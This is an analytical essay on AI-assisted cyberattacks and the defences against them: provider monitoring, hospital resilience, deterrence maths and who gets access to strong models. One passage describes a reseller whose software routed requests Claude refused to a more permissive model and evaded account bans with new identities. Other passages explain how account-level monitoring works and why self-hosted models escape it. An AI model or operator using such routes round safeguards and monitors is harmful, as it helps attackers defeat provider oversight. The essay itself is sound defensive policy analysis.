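A company that hosts an AI model can see its customers' requests and close suspicious accounts. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) covers Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026. Medium- and high-risk users rose from 33% of cases in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. The Chinese state-sponsored campaign of 2025 received the highest possible risk score, although it used about as many techniques as some medium-risk attackers. It stood out because the attackers had built a system in which an AI agent ran the operation. A monitor that looks at a whole account has a better chance of detecting this pattern than one that judges each request separately.

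Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved a Mythos-class model, and in that case someone was using the model's answers to train another model (distillation). This is some evidence that the restrictions and safeguards work, but the study covers only misuse that Anthropic noticed, and only the cases it considered most notable.

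Closing an account may not stop a determined user. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* describes a reseller that gave virus researchers access to Claude in a country that Anthropic does not serve. When Claude refused a request, the reseller's software automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days under new identities. Terrorists could get hacking help in the same way.

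Nobody monitors a model that a group runs on its own machines, so defenders may see nothing until the attack reaches a victim's network. If the group had to rent processors to run thousands of copies of the model, cloud companies could make renting them harder by checking customers' identities.

Police can sometimes disable attackers' tools by seizing internet addresses that the tools must contact to work. In August 2026 the FBI and the US Justice Department disabled QScan and QTRouter, which belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group, in this way, according to Help Net Security's *FBI takes down China-linked hacking network behind attacks on NASA* (2026). QScan hijacked internet-connected devices around the world, and QTRouter sent the group's attacks through those devices to hide the attacks' origin. Police could not disable a downloaded AI model by seizing addresses, because it doesn't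 need to contact its developer.

Monitoring also affects people who have nothing to do with terrorism. Anthropic keeps everything that users send to its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, even when they use them through another company's service. It says it will not use this material for training or for any purpose unrelated to safety. A lawyer or journalist may still not want a confidential document kept for a month. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns businesses that governments might be able to see such records.

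Most of the people a safeguard stops are innocent. According to Forrester, Anthropic says Fable 5 hands requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions a day, 100 of them by terrorists, and its filters stop 1% of all sessions. Even if the filters stop every terrorist, 99,900 of the 100,000 sessions they stop belong to other people. Getting a weaker answer is a small harm, but it would be much worse if the provider's staff read all those conversations or passed them to the police.

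### Limiting the damage

Defenders can also prepare for attackers they fail to stop. After AI models broke into the Zero Energy network, Peter Haigh of the NCSC advised British organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days. He also advised them to disconnect services that don't need the internet, and to be able to isolate and recover a compromised system while critical services continue. Old systems should be taken offline if organisations can't scan, patch or monitor them effectively. Until such systems are removed from the internet, he said, their owners should assume that an intruder may already be inside, according to Help Net Security. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh acknowledged the advice wasn't new, but said it had become more urgent.

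On 30 November, the FBI began Countershift, a campaign that offers advice and does not involve arrests or raids. All 55 FBI field offices will take part over 90 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*. MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* lists its recommendations, which include deciding in advance who can act in an emergency and planning to maintain essential services during an attack. The FBI also wants organisations to check updates before installing them, which is hard to do while following the NCSC's advice to fix vulnerabilities within hours. It is too early to know whether the campaign has changed anything.

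Limiting damage can help even when every intrusion succeeds. Suppose a hospital treats $N$ patients a day. Let $p$ be the chance that an attack shuts down its network in a given year, $T$ the number of days the network is down and $f$ the share of treatments that the hospital has to postpone in that time. The expected number of postponed treatments a year is

$$p \times T \times N \times f$$

In this invented example, a hospital treats 500 patients a day. Without preparation, its network is down for ten days and it postpones 80% of treatments. With tested backups and paper procedures, the network is down for two days and the hospital postpones 30%.

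| | 10% chance of a shutdown | Certain shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Unprepared hospital | 400 treatments postponed | 4,000 |
| Prepared hospital | 30 | 300 |

An attacker with very large computing power might raise $p$, the chance of a shutdown, from 10% to nearly 100%, but no higher than 100%. The other terms depend much more on the hospital's staff, equipment and backups. Even if a shutdown is certain, the prepared hospital postpones fewer treatments than the unprepared one does on average when the chance is only 10%.

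To work without a network, a hospital needs recent printed lists of its patients and their medicines, paper forms for prescriptions, and people to carry test results between departments. Staff have to practise, since many have never worked that way. When ransomware hit Ireland's health service in May 2021, it shut down its computer systems across the country and staff went back to pen and paper. Emergency care continued, but hospitals cancelled many appointments, and restoring all the systems took about four months. Paper procedures are little help if the failure is outside the hospital. The London hospitals affected by the Synnovis attack could not process the blood tests that Synnovis normally ran for them.

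Manual control shortened the blackout caused by a cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid in 2015. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, and most customers had electricity again within hours, long before the power companies had repaired their control systems.

Backups are more useful against terrorists, who mostly want to cause disruption and fear, than against people who steal secrets, because restoring a backup doesn't make stolen data secret again. An intruder who reaches the backups can make a shutdown much longer, so at least one copy has to be kept disconnected from the network.

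An attacker with many AI hackers could try to overwhelm the people who repair systems. Suppose a country has 20 teams that can each restore a hospital's network in two days. If attackers shut down 20 hospitals at once, all of them are restored within two days, but if attackers shut down 100, the last 20 have to wait until the tenth day. Hospitals that can restore their own systems are much less exposed to these delays than hospitals that all rely on the same few experts.

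### Deterrence and attribution

Punishment can deter an attacker who would lose more from it than the attack is worth. Let $B$ be the value of a successful attack to the attacker, $q$ the chance that the victim's government identifies who did it, and $C$ the cost of the punishment that would follow. The threat works if

$$qC > B$$

$C$ can be large for states because they need trade, their officials travel, and their power stations and banks are open to retaliation. The difficulty is with $q$, since hackers who work for states try to hide their origin. In late 2026 hackers broke into several US government systems, including an unclassified one that the CIA used. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that American officials increasingly suspected hackers linked to China, but had not confirmed this publicly, and China denied it. A government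 that can't show who attacked it will find it hard to justify a serious response.

Identifying the attacker isn't always enough. The US sanctioned Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company, in 2025, and the European Union did the same in March 2026. TRT Haber's *FBI, Çin bağlantılı bilgisayar korsanlarının araçlarına el koydu* reports that the FBI later had to disable more hacking tools used by people working for the company.

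For terrorists, the problem is usually $C$. A group that wants publicity may claim responsibility, which raises $q$ without any help from investigators. But the group has no exports to sanction, and governments are already trying to arrest or kill its members, so threatening to do so because of a cyberattack adds very little to $C$.

Governments have had more success against the individuals who help such groups. Malaysian police arrested Ardit Ferizi, who had given Islamic State the details of American military staff, and a US court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2016. An American drone strike in Syria killed Junaid Hussain, the Islamic State hacker who had received the details from him. Long prison sentences may deter skilled people who have careers to lose. AI hackers make this deterrence less effective because a group with a good model needs fewer skilled people.

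A state that might give a terrorist group computing power or a model without safeguards has more to lose than the group does. Deterring the state depends on being able to show that the help came from it, which is harder if the group could have got a similar model elsewhere.

Better defences might also discourage terrorists. A group that expects hospitals to recover from a cyberattack within two days has less reason to attack them, and may turn to something else. The evidence for this is thin, since terrorists have rarely tried serious cyberattacks. A group that gave up on hacking might go back to bombs.

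### Who should have the strongest models

OpenAI argues for giving as many legitimate defenders as possible access to powerful models. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company wants access to depend on objective checks, such as proof of identity, and in April it was expanding its scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

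There is a strong case for giving defenders wide access to the most advanced AI tools. Attackers will be able to download a comparable model within months, while a small hospital may still be waiting for permission to use the best ones. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such tools, but by June it had given Mythos Preview to only about 200 organisations. Defenders who get access can use it well. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British government trials of advanced AI found and fixed more than 1,000 flaws in public systems.

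Selective access also gives a great deal of power to whoever grants it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that both companies profit from deciding who gets access. Governments may also intervene. The White House reportedly urged Anthropic in April not to give the model to more organisations. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that in September President Trump asked both companies to withhold their latest models from British testers until American laboratories had tested them. Britain has since secured continued access.

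The best argument for restricting access to powerful models is that attackers can use a flaw as soon as they have an exploit, while defenders have to wait for a fix and install it. More defenders with better models would find more flaws, but volunteer maintainers would not repair them any faster. Some maintainers have already asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Wide release also helps the least skilled attackers most, including terrorist groups that could not have found or exploited such flaws themselves. A developer that publishes a model's files can never take them back.

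Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether defenders mainly need help finding flaws or more people to fix them. The open-source projects that Anthropic scanned clearly had too few people. A company with its own engineers and neglected code may have both many flaws and enough people to fix them, so it would benefit from a better model immediately.

One compromise is to give people the results of a model's work without letting them direct it. Since August, Anthropic's scanning tool has let customers use Mythos 5 to search their code and suggest repairs, but they can't ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct use. The tool is meant for code that the customer owns, but an attacker could still try to submit a copy of an open-source program to learn where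 its flaws are. The attacker would then need another model to write the exploit.

Access limits suit the first months after a new model appears, when attackers have nothing comparable. The National Academies think these limits may give defenders time but are unlikely to last as AI spreads. Once a downloadable model can do the same work, terrorists can use it to avoid the restrictions. Keeping stronger models from the security staff of a hospital that obeys the rules would then mostly help attackers.
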